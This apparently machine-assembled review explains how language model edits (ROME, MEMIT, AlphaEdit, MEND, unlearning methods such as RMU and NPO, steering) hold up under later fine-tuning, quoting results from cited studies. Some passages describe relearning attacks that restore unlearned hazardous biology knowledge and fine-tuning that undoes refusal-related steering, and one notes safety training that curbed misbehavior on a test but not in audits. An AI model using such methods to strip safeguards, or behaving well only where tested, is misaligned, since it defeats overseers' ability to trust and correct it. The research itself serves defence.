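# The trade-off between precision and durability when editing model behavior

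## What it means for an edit to be precise and to last

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word. Facts change after training ends, and some of what a model learns is wrong, private or dangerous, so developers often want to alter a model after training it. An edit is any deliberate change to a trained model's knowledge or behavior, whatever the method. Developers usually want an edit to be precise, changing one thing and leaving the rest alone, and to last. Many edits fade when somebody trains the model further, and people often suspect that the most precise ones fade first.

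A developer might correct one fact in a model and then pass the model to a customer, who trains it further on unrelated text. Wen and Zhang (2025) tested this sequence in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model from OpenAI. Before the edit, the model's most likely completion of "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" was Microsoft, with a probability of 0.258. They used ROME, a method for changing single facts, to make the answer Apple, which raised Apple's probability to 0.992. The new answer comes from CounterFact, a test set of deliberately false statements, which a model is unlikely to learn from anything except the edit. They then trained the model further on web text from which they had deleted every passage containing the prompt's keywords. Less than halfway through one pass over that text, Apple's probability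 had dropped to 0.297. By 1.6 passes, Apple had left the top three, Microsoft had not returned to it, and the model's first choice was Intel.

A model's weights are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Current systems have billions of them, arranged in layers; GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. The model converts a prompt into lists of numbers, which each layer transforms using its own weights, and the last layer's output becomes a probability for every possible next word. The intermediate lists are called activations. They differ from prompt to prompt, and a particular pattern in them, called a direction, often corresponds to something recognizable, such as a topic or a tone.

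Training compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and computes a gradient, which gives the small change to each weight that would reduce the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the process. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model with a smaller dataset. LoRA, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that are added to them. None of these methods protects a recent edit. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) describes a fact as a pattern over billions of weights, each of which also contributes to thousands of unrelated facts. A gradient step that improves predictions about cooking can therefore change weights that the Apple answer depends on.

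### Four kinds of edit

Knowledge editing changes particular facts. ROME treats part of a middle layer as a lookup memory, in which the activations for a subject retrieve an answer, and computes one small change that attaches a new answer to that subject. MEMIT spreads many such changes over several layers. AlphaEdit confines the change to directions that a sample of other knowledge does not use. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and store corrections in an external memory, with a component that decides for each question whether a correction applies. Researchers score all of these methods on whether the new answer appears, whether it also appears when they reword the question, and whether answers about neighboring subjects stay the same. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that edits made in the weights often decay under later fine-tuning.

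Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge or a capability from a model. The developer supplies a forget set, examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, examples of what it should keep. One simple method, Gradient Difference, trains the model to minimize −L(forget) + L(retain), where L is the prediction error, so that the model gets worse on the forget set and keeps its performance on the retain set. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) treat a model trained from the start without the unwanted data as the ideal, and call it an oracle model. They judge an unlearned model with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune it on the forget set and measure how quickly the capability returns. With standard unlearning methods, a few steps of fine-tuning are often enough to restore it.

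Steering changes a model's activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer picks a concept, computes its direction (for example by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love"), and adds that direction at chosen layers while the model generates text. The weights stay the same, so the developer can switch the change off. A developer can also write a steering change into the weights, but later training can then alter it.

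Safety training tries to change behavior, such as by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Ostermann and colleagues note that this often changes behavior globally. But training can also have a narrow effect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on its Alignment Science Blog that training a model on ethical dilemmas resembling a misbehavior test reduced misbehavior on that test but not in separate automated audits.

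### Footprint, scope and selectivity

A "precise" edit can refer to its footprint, scope or selectivity, and a developer has to distinguish between them. Footprint is which weights, layers or directions the edit changes, and by how much. Scope is the range of inputs on which the developer intends the edit to change behavior. Selectivity is the extent to which the edit changes its target without changing anything else. The Apple edit had a footprint of one layer out of 48, and its scope was a single fact in any wording. A developer can't infer its selectivity from either of these and has to measure it.

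Measuring precision takes test questions both inside and outside the edit's scope, and the ones outside are easy to choose badly. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits leak more onto prompts that share wording with the edited one but call for different information, and recommends such prompts as controls for any kind of edit. Some standard tests include no questions outside the scope. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three collections of edited facts and found that withholding the correction was never the only right action, so an editor that applied its corrections indiscriminately would have done just as well. Withholding corrections improved results only after Singh removed the relevant correction for half the sample.

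An edit that changes only a small part of a model can still affect inputs it wasn't meant to change. A ROME-style edit replaces a weight matrix W with W + uvᵀ, where v is a pattern tuned to the subject and u pushes the output toward the new answer. For an input with activations x, the layer now produces Wx + u(v·x). The added term grows with v·x, the overlap between v and x, so the edit also gives some of this push to other inputs whose activations resemble the subject's.

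Gradient updates have the same form, and the overlaps can be large. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared the updates that unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid". By that comparison, the first update weakens the Spanish fact 84% as strongly as its own target. The activations just before the two answers were very similar because they share most of what they encode (a capital is coming, the sentence needs a name).

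The damage also accumulates over successive edits. In Singh's tests on GPT-2 XL, the scores for retaining earlier edits and preserving unrelated facts both fell to zero after 25 successive ROME edits, and the same collapse occurred on GPT-J, a larger model. MEMIT, which has a wider footprint, kept both scores at 1.0 on GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. *HoReN* (2026) reports that ROME scored 0.03 or lower on all three standard measures after 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B. High scores on the edited facts can hide damage to unrelated ones. *KLOD* (2026) found that the fine-tuning-based editors closest to its own method did well on CounterFact's target facts and rewordings of them, but their scores on unrelated prompts collapsed.

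An edit that changes many layers can still have a narrow effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained LoRA matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, either in every layer or only in an early, middle or late band. One task was to learn behavioral rules, such as asking for a recipient when a request for an email names none. The model then had to refrain from applying the rule when the request did name a recipient. It did so 89.6% of the time with LoRA in every layer, 85.8% with the middle band and 64.2% with the late band. For invented facts the order reversed, with 33.3% for every layer and 57.1% for the late band. The tasks are artificial and each figure averages only three training runs, but this reversal is hard to reconcile with a general rule that smaller edits are more precise.

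### Lasting against what

Durability is how much of an edit's effect remains after a specified later pressure, such as fine-tuning. The pressure has to be specified because an editing method's durability can vary widely from one to another. Wen and Zhang found that ROME's edits were among the least durable under three kinds of fine-tuning and the most durable under a fourth, which used short factual statements formatted like the edits.

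*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) tests an unlearning method of the same name under several of the pressures that an edited model is likely to face. The table adds another pressure, later edits, which matters most when editing facts.

| Later pressure | What happens to the edited model | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Somebody trains it for another purpose, on data that does not concern the target | Wen and Zhang: web text without the prompt's keywords |
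| Training aimed at reversal | Somebody trains it on material like that which the developer removed | Sondej and colleagues: ten passes over related harmful examples, scored on different ones |
| Compression | Somebody stores its weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) to save memory | Sondej and colleagues: answer probability after quantization |
| Rephrased prompts | A user rewords the request or adds worked examples, and the weights stay the same | Sondej and colleagues: five or ten examples ahead of the question |
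| Later edits | The developer makes further changes on top | Singh: successive single-fact edits |

Which rows of the table matter depends on who has the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can apply every pressure in the table, and the developer can't patch copies that have already been downloaded. Outsiders who can only prompt the model are limited to rewording their prompts, but the edit must also survive the developer's own updates.

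An edit lasts only if its effect on behavior survives, and that effect can vanish while the change to the weights stays in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined steering changes written into the weights, including one that suppressed a model's tendency to refuse requests. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning restored 69% of the old behavior, but the measure of how far the weights had reverted was 0.010. The two measures were not significantly correlated across 20 runs. Most of the movement along the edited direction pointed away from the path that would have undone the edit, so inspecting the weights would have wrongly suggested that the edit had lasted. Averages over many edits can also hide losses, because some edits that failed at first begin to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure the share of initially successful edits that fail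 afterwards.

### Why edits might fade: two rival claims

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) were early to raise the concern, in *Edit at your own risk*, that editing makes a model more brittle. They edited image-recognition models, for instance to recognize vehicles on snow, and then tested them on corrupted pictures and on paintings and drawings. The edits tended to reduce the models' general robustness, but methods that changed few parameters often preserved more of it than fine-tuning the whole model did, with exceptions that depended on the layer. The study involved no later training and no language models, so it bears on selectivity more than on durability, but it gives some reason to doubt that a small edit must be fragile.

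Narrow edits to language models may be fragile because they leave most of the old mechanism in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used synthetic tasks to inspect what fine-tuning did inside the model. It rarely altered the underlying capability. It usually added a thin "wrapper" on top, and further fine-tuning on a task that drew on the capability revived it within a few steps. Lee and colleagues tested an idealized case by training a model until its outputs matched an oracle's almost perfectly. The model still relearned the unwanted material much faster than the oracle did, whereas a model trained from random weights on the same outputs relearned about as slowly as the oracle. Since the outputs matched, the difference must lie in what the old weights still held. Wen and Zhang similarly suggest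 that pretraining probably distributes a fact over several layers and teaches it in many phrasings, while an edit puts it in one place. If this is right, an edit has to change more of the model to last.

Sondej and colleagues argue instead that edits are fragile because they are not selective enough. In their account, unlearning methods mostly alter directions that the target shares with ordinary text. In their biology forget set, the strongest directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and common words like "the", while the hazardous details were in weaker ones. They argue that altering the shared directions harms general ability, and that fine-tuning on related text easily reverses the change because that text uses the same directions. Sondej and Yang had reported a matching pattern across 50 unlearning runs. Forgetting that occurred before the error on retained text had risen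 by 0.1% survived a fine-tuning attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible. On this view, more selective edits last longer, and the supposed trade-off between precision and durability results largely from imprecise editing.

Both camps accept that a capability can be recovered after ordinary unlearning, but they disagree about the remedy. A small, highly selective edit helps test their views, because it should fade if the problem is leftover mechanism and last if the problem is poor selectivity. The evidence is mixed. RepSelect was designed to be selective, and after relearning, its reduction in answer probabilities was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best competing method. AlphaEdit was also designed to spare other knowledge, but Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of its edits than of MEMIT's. Broad changes can fade too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment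 midtraining generalize?* describes training on a body of documents, which is a far broader change than a single-fact edit. The harmful effects of this training on alignment tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

The Windows Mobile case fits neither claim neatly. If the old mechanism had survived intact beneath the edit, the model should have gone back to answering "Microsoft", but Wen and Zhang found that the original answer stayed improbable across fifty such edits. Both claims come mainly from work on suppressing or removing capabilities, and an added fact may well fail differently.

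## Changing single facts

Most methods for editing a single fact rest on a claim about where models store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested that claim on GPT-2 XL. In each layer of the model, attention moves information from earlier words to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each word's activations separately. The researchers wanted to know which parts mattered when the model completed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

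Causal tracing takes three runs. The first is normal. The second adds random noise to the words that name the subject, which usually makes the model lose the right answer. The third keeps the noise but restores the activations at one word in one layer to their values from the first run. If the answer becomes likely again, those activations matter for recalling it. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last word of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. At that word, feed-forward networks accounted for 6.6 points of the effect and attention for 1.6.

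### How ROME rewrites an association

A feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming activations into a vector k, called a key. The second, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the word's activations. W is the part that ROME treats as a lookup memory, with keys standing for subjects and values for what the model knows about them. To change a fact, ROME does the following:

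1. It finds the subject's key, k\*, by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the keys.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it. The search penalizes values that change how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower when it moves to Paris. The weights don't change in this step.
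3. It computes a new matrix Ŵ that maps k\* to v\* and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible.

If the columns of K and V are the existing keys and values, the third step minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C is KKᵀ, which measures how strongly each direction features in existing keys. Nobody has a full list of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Like any change of the form W + uvᵀ, the edit also changes the output for another key k, in this case in proportion to k\*ᵀC⁻¹k. C⁻¹ shrinks directions that are common in ordinary text, so whatever the subject shares with most other subjects adds little to that change.

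Meng and colleagues tested single edits on zsRE, a set of questions with true answers. After a ROME edit, the model gave the edited answer 99.8% of the time. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2%, so an edited version that scores around 20% has probably lost everything it gained from editing.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that success at a layer chosen by tracing doesn't show that it is the best layer to edit. ROME's default layer comes from traces averaged over many facts, so it isn't chosen for the individual fact. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. The choice of layer also made little difference to durability. When Wen and Zhang moved their edits among the first ten layers of GPT-2 XL, about the same share survived fine-tuning.

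### Many facts at once, and sparing the rest

ROME demands that its one new fact come out exactly right. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, relaxes that demand so that it can write thousands of facts together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods: ROME imposes an equality, and MEMIT minimizes a sum of squared errors over new and old facts. Its update is

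Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R is the gap between the values the developer wants and those the layer currently produces. C₀ serves the same purpose as C above, but is multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly old associations are preserved.

In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8. It first calculates what the activations at layer 8 should be. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, and MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step. After 10,000 zsRE edits, MEMIT got 96.7% of the new answers right. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, got 21.0%, below the unedited model's 26.4%. MEMIT also did better than ROME when both made one edit at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT forgot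 roughly a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did, although its scores on neighboring facts declined steadily too.

MEMIT weighs old knowledge against new. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the need to choose. Suppose K₀ holds the keys of everything the model should keep. If a change to the weights gives zero when multiplied by K₀, every old key still retrieves its old value. Changes with this property lie in the null space of K₀, which consists of the directions that no existing key uses. AlphaEdit builds a projection matrix P that removes every other component from the change, so that

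(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

To build P, it takes keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, computes K₀K₀ᵀ, and keeps only the directions in which that matrix is close to zero (eigenvalues up to 0.01). The complete update is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix. Compared with MEMIT's formula for successive edits, P is new and I replaces K₀K₀ᵀ.

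AlphaEdit's protection of existing knowledge is approximate, because directions with small eigenvalues are only nearly unused and the method identifies them from a sample of 100,000 facts, not everything the model knows. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in sequence and scored the model on CounterFact. On the new facts, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% and MEMIT 65.7%. AlphaEdit also preserved neighboring facts better than MEMIT, but still damaged them considerably. The score on those facts fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT.

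Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derive all three methods from one objective:

λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The first term, weighted by λ₁, is the error on new facts, and the second, weighted by λ₂, is the error on old ones. MEMIT gives both a finite weight. As λ₁ grows without limit, the solution approaches ROME. As λ₂ grows without limit, it approaches AlphaEdit, which puts preserving old knowledge first.

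They also tested how well edits survive later edits in Llama 3 8B. When edits were applied one after another, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000, the point at which Fang and colleagues had stopped testing. Edits made in a single batch still worked at 10,000. The weights can evidently hold that many facts, and the damage comes from how successive changes accumulate. In their analysis, the bound on the total change grows linearly with the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones, and logarithmically if it takes them into account. Liu and colleagues derived a sequential update that, apart from rounding errors, gives the same weights at every step as making all the edits so far in a single batch.

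### Learning how to edit

MEND makes no assumption about where a fact is. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, start from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use on one corrected example, and train small editor networks to turn it into a better update. The gradient has a simple form, δuᵀ, where u is the input to a layer and δ is the error signal at its output. The editor networks take u and δ and return modified versions, ũ and δ̃, and the edited matrix is

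W̃ = W − αδ̃ũᵀ,

where α is a learned step size. Working on the two vectors keeps the editor networks small, because a matrix with d rows and d columns needs only 2d inputs instead of d².

The editor networks train on example edits with a two-part loss. One part is low if the edited model gives the new answer to a reworded question, and the other is low if its predictions for an unrelated question stay the same. MEND therefore learns selectivity from examples, whereas ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate it from statistics about keys. However, the editor networks only suit the weights they trained on. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND deteriorates as a model's weights move away from those, until it can no longer edit at all. A later method of the same type, MALMEN, can edit thousands of facts at once.

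### What fine-tuning does to the edits

Cheng and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, edit and fine-tuning. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND to put 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts from zsRE or CounterFact into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense reasoning questions or, in some runs, on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. For fine-tuning, they used LoRA, used DoRA (a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of the weights separately), or updated all the weights.

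AlphaEdit is essentially MEMIT with the projection added, so comparing the two comes closest in this work to varying selectivity alone. The table gives the percentage of zsRE edits that succeeded before and after fine-tuning on the commonsense questions. It omits DoRA because two of AlphaEdit's DoRA entries repeat the figures from before fine-tuning.

| Model and number of edits | MEMIT before | MEMIT after LoRA | MEMIT after full fine-tuning | AlphaEdit before | AlphaEdit after LoRA | AlphaEdit after full fine-tuning |
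|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 | 99.07 | 88.79 | 97.95 | 99.33 | 84.74 | 98.50 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | 96.63 | 66.52 | 89.38 | 89.81 | 49.97 | 74.62 |
| GPT-2 XL, 100 | 80.00 | 58.37 | 81.16 | 97.18 | 67.80 | 18.04 |
| GPT-2 XL, 10,000 | 62.61 | 20.34 | 63.39 | 62.34 | 25.80 | 22.09 |
| Llama 2, 100 | 86.03 | 76.30 | 22.67 | 93.33 | 57.96 | 21.83 |
| Llama 2, 10,000 | 48.62 | 48.64 | 14.00 | 84.31 | 46.03 | 24.44 |

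With 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's success rate from 86.03% to 76.30% and AlphaEdit's from 93.33% to 57.96%. AlphaEdit's higher starting point can't explain its larger drop, because it also finished lower. The gap was even wider after full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL, which left MEMIT's edits intact but reduced AlphaEdit's success rate to 18.04%, below what Meng and colleagues had measured for the unedited model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the unused directions that hold AlphaEdit's changes, because those directions hardly affect the fine-tuning loss.

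The paper describes AlphaEdit as consistently more fragile than MEMIT across models, but its figures are mixed. After 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, LoRA fine-tuning reduced MEMIT's success rate by 68% and AlphaEdit's by 59%. With 1,000 edits to GPT-J, both methods lost 14.57 points. Full fine-tuning of Llama 2 removed most of both methods' edits. MEMIT appeared unaffected by LoRA after 10,000 edits to Llama 2, but this means little because fewer than half of those edits had worked in the first place. AlphaEdit's success rate fell a long way in that test, to almost the same level as MEMIT's.

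Fine-tuning also undid some of MEND's edits. With 1,000 zsRE edits, fine-tuning with DoRA reduced MEND's success rate from 82.15% to 63.44% on Llama 3.1 and from 68.32% to 49.77% on GPT-J. On CounterFact, fewer than 1% of MEND's edits had worked before fine-tuning, so there were almost none to undo.

GPT-J is the clearest exception to the general decay. AlphaEdit's success rate with 10,000 CounterFact edits was 98.87% before LoRA and 99.16% after it, while MEMIT's fell by 4.76 points. Part of the reason is that a CounterFact edit succeeds if the new answer is more likely than the old one, whereas a zsRE edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's first choice. After 0.8 passes of fine-tuning, the model's first choice for the Windows Mobile edit was Intel, but Apple was still more likely than Microsoft, so the edit would count as intact under CounterFact's criterion. That criterion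 can't be the whole reason, because LoRA cut AlphaEdit's CounterFact score on Llama 2 from 100% to 66% with only 100 edits.

Cheng and colleagues define the edit flip ratio as the share of initially successful edits that later fail. On zsRE it peaked at 25.27%, for AlphaEdit with 10,000 edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. But in the table, the success rate of the same edits fell by about 40 points, from 89.81% to 49.97%, and losing a quarter of the working edits could have lowered it by no more than 23. CounterFact has the opposite mismatch. DoRA flipped 20.95% of MEMIT's 10,000 edits to GPT-J but lowered the success rate by only 4.64 points. Cheng and colleagues explain such gaps by failed edits that began to work, but fewer than 1% of these edits had failed beforehand. Either the two measures score answers differently or some of the figures are wrong, and the raw success rates are the safer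 guide.

Losses were often larger with more edits. They were also larger after fine-tuning on HotpotQA than on the commonsense questions, perhaps because HotpotQA contains more facts. With 100 zsRE edits made by MEMIT, DoRA left GPT-J at 75.56% after HotpotQA and 89.87% after the commonsense questions. The frequency of the new answer may matter too. Cheng and colleagues looked through examples by hand and found that edits tended to survive when the new answer was a common word such as "English" or "piano", while rarer answers such as "Lecanorales" (an order of fungi) disappeared. But their examples of erased edits also include "Poland" and "Philadelphia", so this is weak evidence. One edit was supposed to make the model say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, but the model answered "United States" until it was fine-tuned, possibly because fine-tuning erased other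 edits that had interfered with this one.

Activation measurements suggest that the strength of an edit also affects whether it survives fine-tuning. Edits that survived had moved the activations more than edits that didn't, although this comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind. Fine-tuning moved the activations much further than editing did, in a direction almost perpendicular to the edit.

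All of these models are small and old by current standards. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and the newest, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. Cheng and colleagues also tried a DeepSeek model but dropped it because the edits themselves failed. With the layers that tracing selected, the success rate was 20.17% for 1,000 edits and 0.4% for 10,000. Results from GPT-J may therefore be a poor guide to editing a current model, let alone to how long the edits would last.

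### Edited facts compared with original ones

Fine-tuning makes models forget things in general, so some of the loss might be unrelated to editing. Wen and Zhang checked this by comparing 50 edited facts with 100 facts that the model had learned in its original training and recalled confidently. They counted a fact as retained if the model's first meaningful word was correct. In GPT-2 XL, retention of the original facts fell to about 80% after an edit and stayed there through all four kinds of fine-tuning. Edited facts began at 100% and usually ended up lower.

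After Llama 3 8B was edited and then fine-tuned on instructions and responses, it retained 37.4% of the edits made with ROME, 63.4% of those made by fine-tuning a single layer, and 81.5% of those made with MALMEN. It retained about 82% of the original facts in each case. By this measure, MALMEN's edits seem to last as well as the original facts, but almost a fifth of them were lost during fine-tuning, whereas most of the loss of original facts had occurred during editing. Confidence doesn't explain why edits fade faster than original facts. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the original facts, and the new answers still faded faster.

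Wen and Zhang found evidence that edited facts are more localized than original ones. They edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, then trained five neighboring layers at a time. This training damaged the edits most when the five layers were centered on layer 10, and less when they were further away. Original facts were retained about equally well whichever layers were trained, as expected if pretraining had spread each fact over many layers.

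Their other results fit less well. ROME and single-layer fine-tuning each changed one layer, but in Llama 3 far more of the fine-tuned edits survived. MEMIT changed six layers of GPT-2 XL, yet fewer of its edits survived than ROME's, possibly because MEMIT wrote ten facts at a time and ROME wrote one. MALMEN's edits were the most durable in Llama 3 even though they occupied only the last six layers. The position of the edited layers might matter more than their number, but no test separated the two. With 50 edited facts, small differences between methods also mean little.

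### Does sparing the edited layer help?

A developer could protect an edit stored in one part of a model by not training that part. Wen and Zhang tested this by editing layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, then fine-tuning only the layers beyond layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived when fine-tuning started at a later layer, and when only the layers beyond 40 were trained, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. Training fewer layers took more steps to reach the same result, and it limits what the model can learn.

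Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with CounterFact edits made to Llama 2 using AlphaEdit. When they fine-tuned only the unedited layers, the success rate fell from 96% to 72% for 100 edits and from 100% to 60.3% for 1,000 edits. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered the rates slightly more, to 66% and 57.8%.

They also report that fine-tuning every layer did the least harm, leaving 98% and 90.55%, but this surprising result is probably a mistake, because both numbers are identical to the ones they give elsewhere for GPT-2 XL after DoRA. Their corresponding figures for Llama 2 are 61% and 56.9%, which would mean that training every layer erased at least as many edits as training only some. The losses from training only the unedited layers don't depend on this comparison.

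The two studies differ in their models, editing methods and number of edits. They also differ in their success criteria, but this sharpens the conflict, because Wen and Zhang used the stricter criterion and still saw edits survive. A more likely cause of the conflict is which unedited layers each study trained. An edit works only if the subject still produces the key that the edit was written for, and the layers below the edit determine that key. Wen and Zhang froze everything up to a late layer, which kept the key and the edited layer's response to it unchanged. Training all the unedited layers would also change the layers below the edit. If this is right, a developer who wants to keep an edit should freeze the edited layer and everything below it.

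### Old answers that come back

An edit can also fail without any further training. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the question. They tried three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that mentions the old fact. In one example, they edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The model gave the new answer until they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front of the prompt.

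With the Wikipedia summaries, Llama 3 returned to the old answer in 72.53% of cases after AlphaEdit, 54.95% after ROME and 52.75% after MEMIT. Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which edits by ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general. That selection should make those three methods look worse than AlphaEdit, yet AlphaEdit reverted more often than ROME and MEMIT here. When the opening text was a question, AlphaEdit reverted slightly less often than the other two (34.52%, against 38.37% for ROME and 37.21% for MEMIT). In Qwen2.5 7B, it also reverted less often than ROME with the Wikipedia summaries (53.57% against 55.95%).

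Xie and colleagues traced the reversions to attention in later layers, which these editing methods don't change. Each layer's attention has several parallel heads, and some of the later heads add information about the old answer just before the model responds. Switching off the most influential heads in a ROME-edited Llama 3 reduced the average probability of the old answer from 57.17% to 35.58% and raised that of the new answer from 16.49% to 20.71%, so the heads explain only part of the problem.

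This result differs from Wen and Zhang's finding that the original answer rarely returned after fine-tuning, but the two studies test the edit under different conditions. Every opening text that Xie and colleagues used contains or describes the old answer, so the later heads could be copying it from the prompt as well as recalling it from the weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated text gives the model no such cue. An edit can therefore pass a test for one kind of reversion and fail the other, so a developer who replaces a fact needs to include prompts that mention the old answer when testing the edit.

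## Removing a capability by changing the whole network

Unlearning fails when the old ability comes back, so researchers test it by trying to restore that ability. This differs from fact editing, which fails when the new answer disappears.

Most standard methods start from the trained model and minimize the sum of two losses, one that worsens performance on the forget set and one that preserves performance on the retain set. Gradient difference, for example, minimizes −L(forget) + L(retain). The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep increasing the error long after the model has become useless on the forget set. When Lee and colleagues used this method to suppress Korean in a small model, the error on Korean text rose from 3.5 to more than 30.

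Maximum entropy gives the training somewhere to stop. It minimizes

L(uniform) + L(retain),

where L(uniform) measures how far the model's predictions on forget text are from giving every possible next word the same probability. With this method, the error on Korean leveled off at about 12, which is roughly what blind guessing would produce.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations instead of outputs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it. Its loss is

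‖h(x) − c·u‖² + ‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²,

where x is forget text, y is retain text, h gives the activations at a chosen layer, and h₀ gives those of the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. Training therefore replaces the activations for forget text with something meaningless and keeps the activations for retain text as they were.

The same paper supplied WMDP, the usual test, which consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Guessing scores about 25%, so an ideal method would bring a model down to that level without lowering its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain term) and maximum entropy brought WMDP scores close to 25% but also lowered MMLU scores substantially.

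A score near 25% shows only that the model doesn't give the right answers when asked. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used negative preference optimization (NPO) to unlearn hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, an open model. NPO treats the forget text as examples of what the model should avoid. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell to 26%. One pass of fine-tuning on 20 examples from the forget set raised it to 43%, and 60 examples raised it to 63%, close to the original model's accuracy.

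Slow relearning can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for relearning. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little, but their general behavior had already collapsed.

### Testing whether the information is gone

Another weakness of relearning tests is that fine-tuning on the forget set may teach the model the material again. There is also no obvious standard for how quickly a model must relearn the material to show that the knowledge was never removed.

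Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition. Take a question that general knowledge can't settle, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should carry no trace of which year was correct. Let θ be the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and Y the answer, treated as a random variable. Removal then means

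I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute how much information about unlearned facts remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, unlearned all of them, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They then fine-tuned the model on T and tested it on V. Since knowing T doesn't help the model guess V, any improvement on V must draw on information that unlearning had left in the weights.

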